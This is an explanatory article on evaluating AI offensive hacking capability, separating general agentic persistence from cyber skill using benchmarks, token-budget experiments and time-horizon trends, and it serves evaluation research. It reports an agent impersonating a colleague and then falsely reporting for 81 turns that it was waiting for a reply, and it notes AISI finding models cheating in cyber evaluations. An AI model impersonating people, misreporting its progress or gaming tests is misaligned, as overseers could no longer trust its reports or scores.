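# How much of AI's growing hacking ability comes from general persistence, and how much from cyber skill

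## What a hacking score measures, and why it mixes two abilities

Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to gain control without permission. Government institutes and the companies that build large language models test new models for this ability, because a model that can break into a network unaided is useful to criminals and hostile states as well as to defenders. A high enough score can act as a threshold trigger, which obliges a developer or regulator to test again, add safeguards or stop.

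Hacking scores have climbed steeply. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level hacking exercises used by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). About a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time.

A hacking score could rise like that for two reasons. The model may have learned more about breaking into computers, or it may have become better at long tasks of every kind, so that it no longer loses track partway through an attack whose individual steps it could already perform. Real models have probably done some of both, and the proportions matter for policy. A developer can leave hacking material out of training or block hacking requests, but it can hardly remove the ability to finish long tasks, because people buy the product for that ability.

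### Persistence and skill

An AI agent is a language model running inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. General agentic persistence is an agent's ability to keep working productively on a long task in any domain. It includes planning, keeping track of the task's current state, checking results and recovering from errors.

Persistence here includes checking for and correcting mistakes, as well as continuing to work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored. The agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The task was not technically hard, and the agent kept going, but it never stopped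 to check its work. The same researchers used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs. In 72% of them, evidence of the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

Developers build persistence largely through long-horizon agentic training, in which models work on tasks that take many steps with tools. This training mostly uses reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good outcomes. The tasks don't need to be related to security.

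In security, the word "persistence" already has another meaning. *Persistence*, an entry in the catalogue of attack and defence methods published by the American non-profit MITRE, covers the techniques intruders use to keep their access to a system through restarts and changed credentials. An agent can be very persistent in the general sense without ever installing a backdoor.

Domain skill is knowledge and practised technique specific to one field. The knowledge consists of recalled facts, such as which versions of a program contain a known flaw or what protections a browser puts around its memory. Technique is the ability to use those facts, for example to work from a crash to a reliable way of overwriting memory. Someone can give an agent the facts in a page of text, but technique is much harder to pass on, for models as for people.

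### Five kinds of test

Most published scores come from five kinds of test, which draw on persistence and skill in different proportions.

- Knowledge questions ask a model about security in writing, with no tools and nothing to attack. They come nearest to measuring recalled facts alone, since a single answer leaves little room for planning or recovery.
- A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained hacking exercise, which the agent solves by finding a hidden string. Even the expert-level ones, according to UK AISI, "only test specific skills in isolation".
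- Vulnerability reproduction starts from a weakness that somebody has already found: Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CyberGym*, give the agent a written description of a flaw and the unrepaired source code, for 1,507 flaws in 188 software projects. The agent succeeds if it writes an input that crashes the unrepaired program and does not crash the repaired one.
- Exploit development means turning a known weakness into working unauthorised control. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, take 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and grade how far an agent climbs a ladder of 16 capabilities, from executing the faulty code to running any code it likes.
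- A cyber range is a simulated network that an agent must attack through a long chain of steps. Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, tested models on a 32-step attack on a corporate network, arguing that CTFs and question-and-answer tests miss state tracking and error recovery.

Finding a weakness in software, called vulnerability discovery, is a separate task from reproducing the weakness or developing an exploit for it. CyberGym tests discovery in an optional setting, where the agent gets the code but no description of the weakness.

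Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept, such as an input that crashes a program, shows that a bug is reachable, but not that an attacker can do harm with it. What a hacking score measures therefore depends a good deal on how far toward a working attack the test goes. ExploitBench goes as far as code execution, while the benchmark in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) stops at five intermediate building blocks inside the Linux and Windows kernels.

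ExploitBench also gives some reason to distinguish facts from technique. Lee and Brumley gave every model 300 turns and the patch that repairs the flaw, so the models already had the most useful facts. The eight publicly available models they tested in May 2026 routinely reached the faulty code and triggered crashes. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got past the V8 sandbox (a wall around the memory that a web page's code may touch) and seized control of the program's execution, and it did so for only one flaw. Coaching the models mid-run did not remove the barrier. That looks more like a lack of technique than a lack of facts or persistence, although some of the models might have got further with more than 300 turns.

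### The arithmetic of a long attack

In a simplified attack of 32 steps, where each step succeeds 95% of the time and a single failure ends the attack, the chance of finishing is 0.95³², or 19%.

If the model now notices each failure and retries that step once, the step fails only if both tries fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The chance of finishing rises to 0.9975³², or 92%, even though the model has learned nothing new about hacking.

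A tester who sees only the final 92% cannot tell how the model got there. A model that could not recover from mistakes, but was skilled enough to get each step right at the first try 99.75% of the time, would have the same score. To tell the two cases apart, the tester needs the record of the run, including its failures and second tries.

Next, suppose that one of the 32 steps needs a technique that works for this model only 2% of the time. A retry raises that step's success rate to 1 − 0.98², or just under 4%, so the whole attack succeeds 3.7% of the time. Retrying adds only about three percentage points here, compared with 73 in the earlier chain. If the model learned the technique well enough to succeed 95% of the time, as it does on the other steps, the whole attack would again succeed 92% of the time.

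If each try at the 2% step has an independent chance of success, a model that tries 35 times will succeed at least once slightly more often than not. A large enough token budget (the total amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt at a task) could then substitute for skill. But the 2% could instead mean that the model knows the trick for one target in fifty, in which case retrying won't help with the others.

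Some evidence supports the gloomier reading. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of repeated runs collected by METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents. In 83% of cases, one agent's runs at one task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs had been independent. The analysis covers whole tasks rather than single steps, but it suggests that many failures repeat.

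Retrying may also be riskier in a real attack than in a test. Attackers sometimes get only one attempt with an exploit, which is why, as Cheng and colleagues note, stability matters so much to exploit buyers and sellers. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) lists poor representation of defensive monitoring as a limitation of ordinary CTFs. A test in which failed attempts set off no alarms will tend to overstate how much persistence would help in a real attack.

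### How far real agents follow the simple model

The rule that an attack of *t* steps succeeds with probability *p*ᵗ, where *p* is the chance of getting one step right, assumes that every step carries the same independent risk and that the model never corrects itself. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this rule to calculate how many steps a model can take before its chance of having made no errors drops to *s*. The answer is ln *s* / ln *p*, which means that small gains in accuracy per step produce large gains in length. A model that is right 95% of the time per step has an even chance of completing about 13 steps without an error, while one that is right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing about 69.

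Sinha and colleagues then tested models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to words. On every turn, it was given a word and had to look up the number and add it to a running total. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, even the best fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Bigger models lasted longer, although the task required no knowledge that the smaller ones lacked. This is clear evidence that models can differ in persistence even when they are equal in the relevant skill.

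The experiment also undermines the assumption of equal, independent steps. When the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more mistakes later. Models that reason before answering did not show this effect, and they ran far longer, with GPT-5 carrying out more than 2,100 steps in one turn. Zhao found another problem with this assumption in four preregistered experiments on two open models. When asked for twice as many steps, the models did the same first steps less accurately. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause.

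The ability to recover from errors affects an agent's chance of finishing a long task more than anything else. In an illustrative model by Wang, Wen and colleagues, an agent makes an error on 3% of steps, and an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of becoming fatal on each later step. About one run in ten survives 100 steps if the agent cannot recover, compared with about six in ten if it has a 25% chance per step of catching and fixing the error.

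A model's time horizon also mixes persistence with skill. It is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, that the model completes at a stated success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), a paper from METR, introduced the measure. When Kwa and colleagues read through failed runs, they found that newer models were better at adapting to mistakes and also better at the parts that needed logic or code.

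The way success falls with task length also doesn't show how much is due to persistence and how much to skill. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a constant risk of failure per minute as a baseline. Under that rule, the tasks a model finishes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it finishes half the time. Kwa and colleagues found them only a sixth to a quarter as long, so success falls more gradually with length than the rule predicts. In 2026 Ord concluded that the risk probably declines as a task goes on, which would reflect persistence. Zhao proves that the curve cannot show this, because uneven skill can produce the same gradual slope. If some tasks suit the agent and others do not, its successes on long tasks come mostly from those that suit it, which makes the slope gradual even if the risk is constant within every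 task.

### Why the two contributions do not add up

Suppose a developer could train four versions of one model: one with long-horizon agentic training, one with hacking training, one with both, and one with neither. The scores below are invented.

| | No domain training | Domain training |
|---|---|---|
| No agentic training | 10 | 20 |
| Agentic training | 40 | 80 |

How much of the rise from 10 to 80 comes from agentic training depends on the order in which the two kinds of training are added. Agentic training adds 30 points if it comes first (from 10 to 40) and 60 if it comes after domain training (from 20 to 80). Domain training adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second. Order matters because, in a task like the 32-step attack, recovering from errors helps little while the agent can't do one of the steps, and mastering that step helps little if the agent never reaches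 it.

Sober (1994), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, starts from a case where this kind of question has a clear answer. A physicist can work out how much of a particle's acceleration is due to gravity and how much to electricity, because the joint effect of the two forces is the sum of what each would have done alone. In the table, the separate effects add up to 30 + 10 = 40 points, but the actual rise is 70, so the remaining 30 points come from the combination.

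A common remedy is to average each kind of training's contribution over both orders. Agentic training gets (30 + 60) / 2 = 45 points and domain training gets (10 + 40) / 2 = 25, which add up to the full 70. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It gives each kind of training the points it produces alone, plus half of the 30 points that only the combination produces.

Splitting the joint part evenly is a reasonable convention for sharing credit, but it doesn't predict what would happen if the training changed. If a developer left domain training out of the finished model, the score would fall by 40 points, from 80 to 40, rather than by the 25 points that the even split credits to domain training. The split also depends on the scale. Agentic training multiplies the score by four with or without domain training, and domain training doubles it with or without agentic training, so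 there is no joint part to split when gains are measured as ratios.

This problem also arises in studies of AI progress. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) divides the gains in image recognition among better algorithms, more computing power and more data. Because the shares depend on the order of substitution, it uses Shapley values, which average over the possible orders. Even after this averaging, the share credited to algorithms ranged from 25% to 71%, depending on which two models the paper compared. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds a strong interaction in language models. Two innovations whose benefit grows with computing power make up 88% of its extrapolated estimate of the efficiency gains (on a logarithmic scale), so the credit they deserve depends on how much computing power one assumes. There is no reason to expect gains in hacking scores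 to be easier to divide, and a claim that "60% of the gain is persistence" means little unless its author says what was compared.

### Ways to pull them apart

An ablation is an experiment that removes or varies one factor and holds the rest fixed, to see what that factor contributes. Four approaches of this kind are relevant to hacking scores, though some fit the definition more loosely than others.

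- Vary the token budget: the model, its training, the scaffold and the tasks stay fixed.
- Compare domains: the models and the budget stay fixed while the subject changes, say from hacking to mathematics.
- Add or withhold domain training: the starting model and its general training stay fixed.
- Add or withhold information: the trained model and its budget stay fixed while the agent receives more or fewer facts.

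Varying the budget is the easiest approach, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) does this across hacking, software, mathematics and medicine. But a larger budget only gives a model the opportunity to persist, and a model that spends the extra budget waiting gains nothing from it.

Comparisons between domains are harder to interpret because hacking overlaps so much with programming. A model that improves at both may have become more persistent, or just better at programming. The overlap is limited, though. Wang, Shi and colleagues found in 2025 that models specialised for software engineering solved at most 2% of CyberGym's tasks.

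CyberGym has four levels that vary how much information the agent gets. The first gives it only the code. The second adds a description of the flaw, the third adds a trace of the crash, and the fourth adds the patch and the repaired code. Any gain between levels comes from the added information, since the agent's technique has not changed.

Changing the domain training is the most direct test and the most expensive. Few people outside the large developers can run it on a leading model, though Anthropic has left cyber training out of a recent one. The result depends on the starting point. In the invented table, adding domain training to a model with no agentic training raises its score by 10 points, while withholding it from a model with agentic training lowers the score by 40, so two laboratories could each report a correct figure and appear to disagree.

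## The UK AI Security Institute's experiments with larger token budgets

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues at UK AISI published results from testing 12 models on seven benchmarks with different token budgets, including much larger ones than testers usually allow. They mainly wanted to know whether ordinary tests stop too early and so understate what models can do. Their data also provide some evidence about how much persistence contributes to a hacking score.

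### Twelve models and seven benchmarks

The main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. All six attempted five benchmarks unrelated to security. TerminalBench consists of practical command-line tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro tests whether models can make changes to real software. FrontierMath contains very hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Humanity's Last Exam contains expert questions from many academic fields. In HealthBench, the model replies to medical conversations and a second language model grades the replies against doctors' marking schemes. The models had tools only for the first three benchmarks.

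For hacking, the team reused data that UK AISI had already collected. Ten models had attempted 71 CTFs, and five had attempted "The Last Ones", the cyber range with the 32-step attack on a corporate network. The oldest model in the hacking data is OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and the newest is Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. The main experiment did not include either model.

Besides raising the budget, the researchers made two changes that help a model use it. The first was context compaction. A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so whenever the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary the model wrote. The second change let the model submit up to 999 answers per run instead of one. If it kept submitting the same answer, another language model ended the run.

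Every model made five runs on each task with feedback and five without, except on the hacking tasks, where all runs used feedback. With feedback, the model was told after each submission whether its answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). Without feedback, it was told only that its answer had been saved.

### The scaling curve and its slope at the cap

Suppose that in run *i* a model gives its first correct answer after κᵢ tokens. The run counts as 0 before that point and as 1 from then on:

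Sᵢ(t) = 1 if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

If the model never answers correctly, Sᵢ stays at 0. The scaling curve is the average over all *N* runs:

S(t) = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ(t).

This is the share of runs that have succeeded by *t* tokens. It can't fall, since a later wrong answer doesn't cancel an earlier right one.

If the curve is still rising when the budget runs out, the final score is only a lower bound. To measure this, McFadyen and colleagues calculated the slope at the cap:

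g = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2.

The slope is measured in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. For example, a model that has solved 60% of its runs by 25 million tokens and 63% by 50 million has a slope of 3/log₁₀(2), or about 10 points. The researchers treated any slope below 1 point as a plateau.

By this measure, all ten models were still improving on the CTFs at the cap of 50 million tokens, and all six were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million. On The Last Ones, where the cap was 100 million, three of the five models were still improving. The other two had levelled off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at a low score and Mythos Preview at a high one. On HealthBench, all six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, the budget that testers usually allow.

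However, a model needs only two extra successes in the last 25 million tokens to clear the 1-point line, because five runs at each of 71 CTFs make 355 runs per model. The finding for all ten models therefore shows that late successes happen, but gives little indication of how common they are. AISI's July 2026 post, *More compute, more capability*, gives a better indication. About 8% of the tasks in the institute's suite of narrow hacking tasks were solved only once the budget reached 10 million tokens or more, and some needed as many as 50 million.

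Those late successes are cheap. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 post about joint work with the AI security company Irregular, put the average cost of a run with a 50-million-token limit at around $10. Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the one before.

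Outside hacking, the average gain from the usual budget to the study's cap varied widely:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
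| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software are small because testers already allow generous budgets there, and most of the benefit comes before this comparison's starting point. When AISI started from 1 million tokens instead, going to 10 million raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench performance, by contrast, stays flat even from a very low starting budget.

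### Reach, efficiency and reliability

Newer models did better at large budgets on almost every benchmark. To find out what had improved, McFadyen and colleagues divided the progress into reach, efficiency and reliability. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, a rule meant to exclude lucky successes. Efficiency is the number of output tokens the model needs to solve the tasks within its reach, and reliability is the share of runs in which it solves them.

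They then estimated how each part changed with a model's release date. For reach, the equation was

u = α + β·g + γ·π + δ·g·π + ε.

Here *u* is 1 if the task is within the model's reach and 0 if it isn't. The release date *g* is scaled so that the oldest and newest models are one unit apart, and π is the rate at which the other models typically solve the task, so a high π means an easy task. Both *g* and π are centered on their averages. The coefficient β therefore estimates the difference between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty, and δ shows whether that difference depends on difficulty. The equations for efficiency and reliability have nearly the same form, with efficiency measured as the base-10 logarithm of the tokens used.

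The values of β for four of the benchmarks were:

| Benchmark | Reach | Efficiency (negative means fewer tokens) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber CTFs | +0.488 | −0.599 | +0.218 |
| TerminalBench | +0.248 | −0.174 | +0.146 |
| FrontierMath | +0.631 | −0.165 (not significant) | +0.605 |
| HealthBench | +0.097 | −0.294 | +0.009 (not significant) |

On the CTFs, the newest model could solve about 49 percentage points more of the tasks than the oldest. On the tasks each could solve, the newest model's success rate was 22 points higher, and it used about a quarter as many tokens (10^−0.599 ≈ 0.25).

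The gains in reach were larger on harder CTFs. The value of δ was −0.760, so on a task that other models solve 30 points less often than average, the estimated gap between the oldest and newest models widens from 49 points to about 72. This is partly because every model could reach 27 of the 71 CTFs, so newer models had no room to improve on those.

Reach and reliability grew even more on FrontierMath than on the CTFs, although the FrontierMath estimates rest on only 12 problems. Knowing how to break into computers doesn't help with number theory, so an improvement in some general ability could explain the growth on both. Two separate improvements in skill could also explain it, because developers train their models on mathematics too.

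The efficiency figures are tentative evidence of a gain specific to hacking. Token use fell more on the CTFs than on any of the other five benchmarks in this analysis. Newer models solving a different set of tasks can't fully explain the reduction, because on the 27 CTFs that every model could reach, the newest still needed only about 40% of the tokens that the oldest did, compared with about 61% on the equivalent TerminalBench tasks. Recognising the weakness early should reduce the number of tokens a model uses, whereas more patience alone should increase it.

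That hint is tentative for two reasons. First, avoiding dead ends also saves tokens, and noticing that an approach has failed is part of persistence. Second, the hacking data include Mythos Preview, a much stronger hacker than earlier models, while the TerminalBench data stop at GPT-5.4, so some of the difference between the benchmarks may come from the difference in models.

### Why longer tasks need more tokens

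In its July post AISI compared the tokens an agent needs with the time a skilled person would take. It used 78 of its own CTFs and 211 software tasks from METR, and for each one took the cheapest successful run by any model. In both sets, the number of tokens followed a power law,

tokens ≈ a × (human time)ᵇ,

with *b* between about 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is that a one-minute task costs an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week's work billions. Those round numbers climb faster than the fitted law, under which an hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, so they are only a loose guide.

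In mathematics, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the tokens that models spend per correct answer with the times of the five fastest human solvers, and most of its exponents were also below 1. But the models' success rate dropped to 50% on problems that take strong human solvers only a few hours, so they were failing before the cost of tokens became the limit.

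The power law explains much of the steady rise in the CTF curves. A benchmark contains tasks of many lengths, and each increase in the budget gives models enough tokens to finish some of the longer ones. The Last Ones is an extreme case. It would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which lowers any estimate of a model's time horizon.

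But the number of tokens a task needs isn't fixed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, describes six hacking tasks that AISI estimates would each take an expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens per task, which by the rule of thumb is enough for an hour or two of human work. Persistence alone can't explain this result. Mythos Preview must have worked more directly than earlier models, because it knew more, wasted less effort, or both.

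OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the same six tasks on every attempt within 2.5 million tokens, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed the token cap. The model already had the skill to solve the sixth task and only needed more tokens.

### Does a gain from budget mean persistence?

When one model solves more tasks with a larger budget, new training can't be the reason. Persistence is the obvious alternative, and the March post supports it. According to AISI, many older models levelled off early because they struggled to keep track of state, recover from failures and plan over long stretches, while recent models could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. But AISI gives no count of these failures in the post, and acknowledges that it couldn't say exactly how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model. For instance, the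 scaffold's context compaction handles some of the remembering that the model would otherwise have to do.

A model can also use extra tokens to repeatedly abandon its work and start again from nothing. Some of these attempts will succeed, so its success rate will rise with the token budget, just as a persistent model's does. To distinguish restarting from persistence, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten runs a tenth as long, keeping the total number of tokens the same and counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. Each short run started from nothing, without the earlier work that a long run can build on.

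On average, the ten short runs did better than the one long run on all five benchmarks where the team compared them. The gap was large on Humanity's Last Exam (61% against 42%) and small on TerminalBench (72% against 66%) and FrontierMath (65% against 63%). The short runs' advantage tended to shrink in newer models. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run on FrontierMath, and Opus 4.6 also did on TerminalBench.

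That reversal is the best evidence in the study that persistence itself has improved. Newer models solve more tasks on the first try, which would shrink the benefit of fresh starts but wouldn't make ten of them worse than one long run. The evidence is thin, with only 12 problems in FrontierMath, and it doesn't include hacking, because the team left the CTFs out of this comparison. The advantage of long runs also doesn't hold everywhere. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that on open-ended tasks, where an answer can always be improved, long agent runs eventually did worse than independent attempts with the same number of tokens.

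A persistent model also needs some skill to make progress. Sonnet 4.5 had up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, but it plateaued at a low level well before it had used them. It may have lost its way or met a step it didn't know how to do, and the curve looks the same in both cases. Similarly, a newer model may solve a harder CTF because it recovers from a mistake that stopped its predecessor, or because it knows a technique that its predecessor didn't.

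*AgentXploit* (2026) tests whether agents can find and exploit weaknesses in the software that AI agents run on. Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, succeeded on 38.4% of the tasks with its default token cap and on 45.8% with four times as many tokens. The paper's own system, also called AgentXploit, uses one agent to analyse the code and another to exploit it, and it succeeded on 59.3%. With the same cap per task as AgentXploit, Codex reached 46.3%. The larger budget therefore closed about a third of the gap, and the other 13 points came from AgentXploit's purpose-built design or from some other difference between the systems.

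A model may also succeed in these tests by cheating, with little persistence or skill. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Longer runs give models more time to find shortcuts, so some late successes could be the result of cheating.

### What the HealthBench contrast can show

A larger token budget didn't help as much in medicine, which HealthBench tests, as it did in hacking. HealthBench therefore looks like a useful control, because one might expect the larger budget to help equally in both if persistence were all that mattered.

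But HealthBench gives a model very little to persist at, since it has no tools to run and no system that responds when the model tries something. The HealthBench curve is flat largely because the runs ended before reaching the larger budgets. All the runs without feedback ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and none used the full 10 million tokens, whereas about a third of the runs without feedback on TerminalBench did.

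The flat curve also depends on how the tokens are spent. When McFadyen and colleagues counted a HealthBench answer as a success if it scored above 0.38, the median, at least one of ten short runs succeeded on 78% of tasks, while a single long run succeeded on 50%. Some of that gain may come from lucky marking, because the grader's scores often differed from those of two stronger models by a fifth of the scale or more. The researchers point out that its errors went equally in both directions, so they cancel in an average. But when only the best of ten attempts counts, the errors raise the success rate, because the best attempt is often the one marked most generously.

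AISI draws a more modest conclusion from HealthBench, that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. The contrast therefore has more to do with the tasks than the models. A persistent model gains so much in hacking because it can check against the target whether an attack has worked. The contrast can't show how much of the rise in hacking scores came from persistence, since even a very persistent model would gain little on HealthBench.

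### The help that feedback gave

In the hacking runs, the model always learned whether it had completed the task, though it got no hints about partial progress. It therefore never had to judge for itself whether it had finished. Persistence includes checking one's own results, so these runs tested only part of it.

On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmitting answers raised the success rate by 25 percentage points with feedback and 9 without it. On TerminalBench, it raised the rate by 12 points with feedback and 8 without it, and a closer statistical comparison found that feedback had no significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded or on how many submissions a successful run needed.

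CTFs are more like TerminalBench than like an exam, because the agent works inside a computer system that responds to its actions. Feedback therefore probably raised the hacking scores only a little. Only hacking runs without feedback could confirm that.

### What a cleaner experiment would vary

A cleaner version of the study would test the same models on every benchmark, whereas Mythos Preview appeared only in the hacking results. It would run the CTFs and ranges with and without feedback, and compare one long run with ten short ones on those tasks too.

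A better experiment would also set several budgets in advance and tell the model which one it had. McFadyen and colleagues drew their curves from single long runs, taking the score at 2 million tokens from a run that could have gone on to 50 million. METR (2026) warns that this isn't the same as giving a model 2 million tokens to begin with, because an agent that knows its budget may plan differently. An agent with a small budget might try the most promising attack immediately, in which case the curves would exaggerate what a larger budget adds.

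Measuring skill separately requires a test that leaves as little room for persistence as possible. *CT0* (2026), which tests a language model built for cybersecurity, comes close. It splits 40 CTF challenges into 171 smaller questions and gives the model one attempt at each, with at most five steps and no extended reasoning. If a model can answer every question from a challenge this way but fails the whole challenge even with 50 million tokens, it lacks persistence. If it also fails one of the questions, a lack of skill is at least part of the problem.

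A developer could go further and train persistence directly while the field stays the same. *FC-SWE* (2026) did this for software engineering. During training, the agent could retry a task it had failed, with information about what had gone wrong. A comparison version was trained the same way but without that information. The two performed similarly on the first attempt, solving 41.7% and 40.4% of tasks. The agent trained with the information then solved 19.0% of the tasks it had initially failed, compared with 12.6% for the other version. It also kept improving well beyond the two attempts used in training, reaching 70.7% after 11 attempts, while the original model reached 61.1%.

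Those two versions differ almost entirely in recovery, which a larger token budget alone can't isolate. Giving a model the same training on software tasks and then testing it on CTFs would show how much an improvement in recovery raises its hacking score without any new training in hacking.

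## Cyber scores and general scores across model generations

If persistence explains most of the rise in hacking scores, a model's results in other subjects should predict how well it hacks. One check is whether hacking ability has grown as fast as ability in related work, such as software engineering. A more useful check is whether some models hack much better or worse than their general scores predict. Published results allow rough versions of both checks.

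### How testers estimate a time horizon

Comparisons of speed rely on time horizons. To estimate one, testers need to know how long each task takes a human expert. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then makes six runs at each task, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. The curve has the form

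p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ),

where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon and *k* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/k). If *k* is 1 and the 50% horizon is two hours, the 80% horizon is only 30 minutes, so it matters which of the two a tester reports.

GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, which refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Its chance of success varied among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. A horizon can therefore lengthen because a model masters a kind of task that it always used to fail, with no gain in persistence.

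To find the doubling time, testers plot the horizons of the best models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve.

### The hacking trend and the software trend

AISI tracks the 80% horizon on its narrow hacking tasks, giving each model 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing about 2.8-fold a year. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing nearly sixfold a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored well above both trends, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

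AISI also calculated a doubling time from METR's results on software tasks over the same period. It was 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. The difference between 4.2 months for software tasks and 4.7 for hacking is too small to mean much, because the hacking estimate ranges from 4.1 to 5.0 months depending on which single model is left out.

Two independent series give similar figures. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, reported a doubling time of roughly five months across five hacking benchmarks. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that worked with ten professional security experts, found a doubling time of six months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

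| Series | Subject | Success rate | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 estimate | Hacking | 50% and 80% | 8 |
| AISI, since late 2024 | Hacking | 80% | 4.7 |
| Peters, June 2025 estimate | Hacking | 50% | about 5 |
| Lyptus, since 2019 | Hacking | 50% | 9.8 |
| Lyptus, since 2024 | Hacking | 50% | 5.7 |
| METR's data, since late 2024 | Software | 80% | 4.2 |

General ability has grown at about the same pace. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-5 scores 150. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first models that reason before answering appeared. Models without that ability had improved by 6 points a year. When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that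 rate, 14 points a year would double the horizon about every 4.3 months.

These figures are uncertain. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of its hacking tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. The best models' time horizons depend on the six tasks of eight hours or more. Few people have attempted these tasks, none takes longer than 12 hours, and the models almost always succeed at them, so the suite can barely measure the models' limits. METR has the same problem with its software tasks, and warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier models.

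AISI has since moved on to harder tests. The posts listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, which run to late October 2026, include no newer doubling time. In December, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a harder cyber range. Both models solved the range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. That is a large improvement, but success on a single range can't be used to extend a doubling trend.

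### How the token cap changes the trend

AISI keeps the cap at 2.5 million tokens to compare new models with old ones, and because without a cap the best models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. In July 2026, AISI re-estimated the horizons at several token budgets. For the best models, the 80% horizon was roughly two hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. The 14-hour figure is an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite in May was 12 hours.

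Because newer models gain more from a larger budget, the trend for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A slope 60% steeper divides the doubling time by 1.6, which would turn 4.7 months into about 2.9. (This is only an illustration, because the 4.7 months come from an earlier set of models.)

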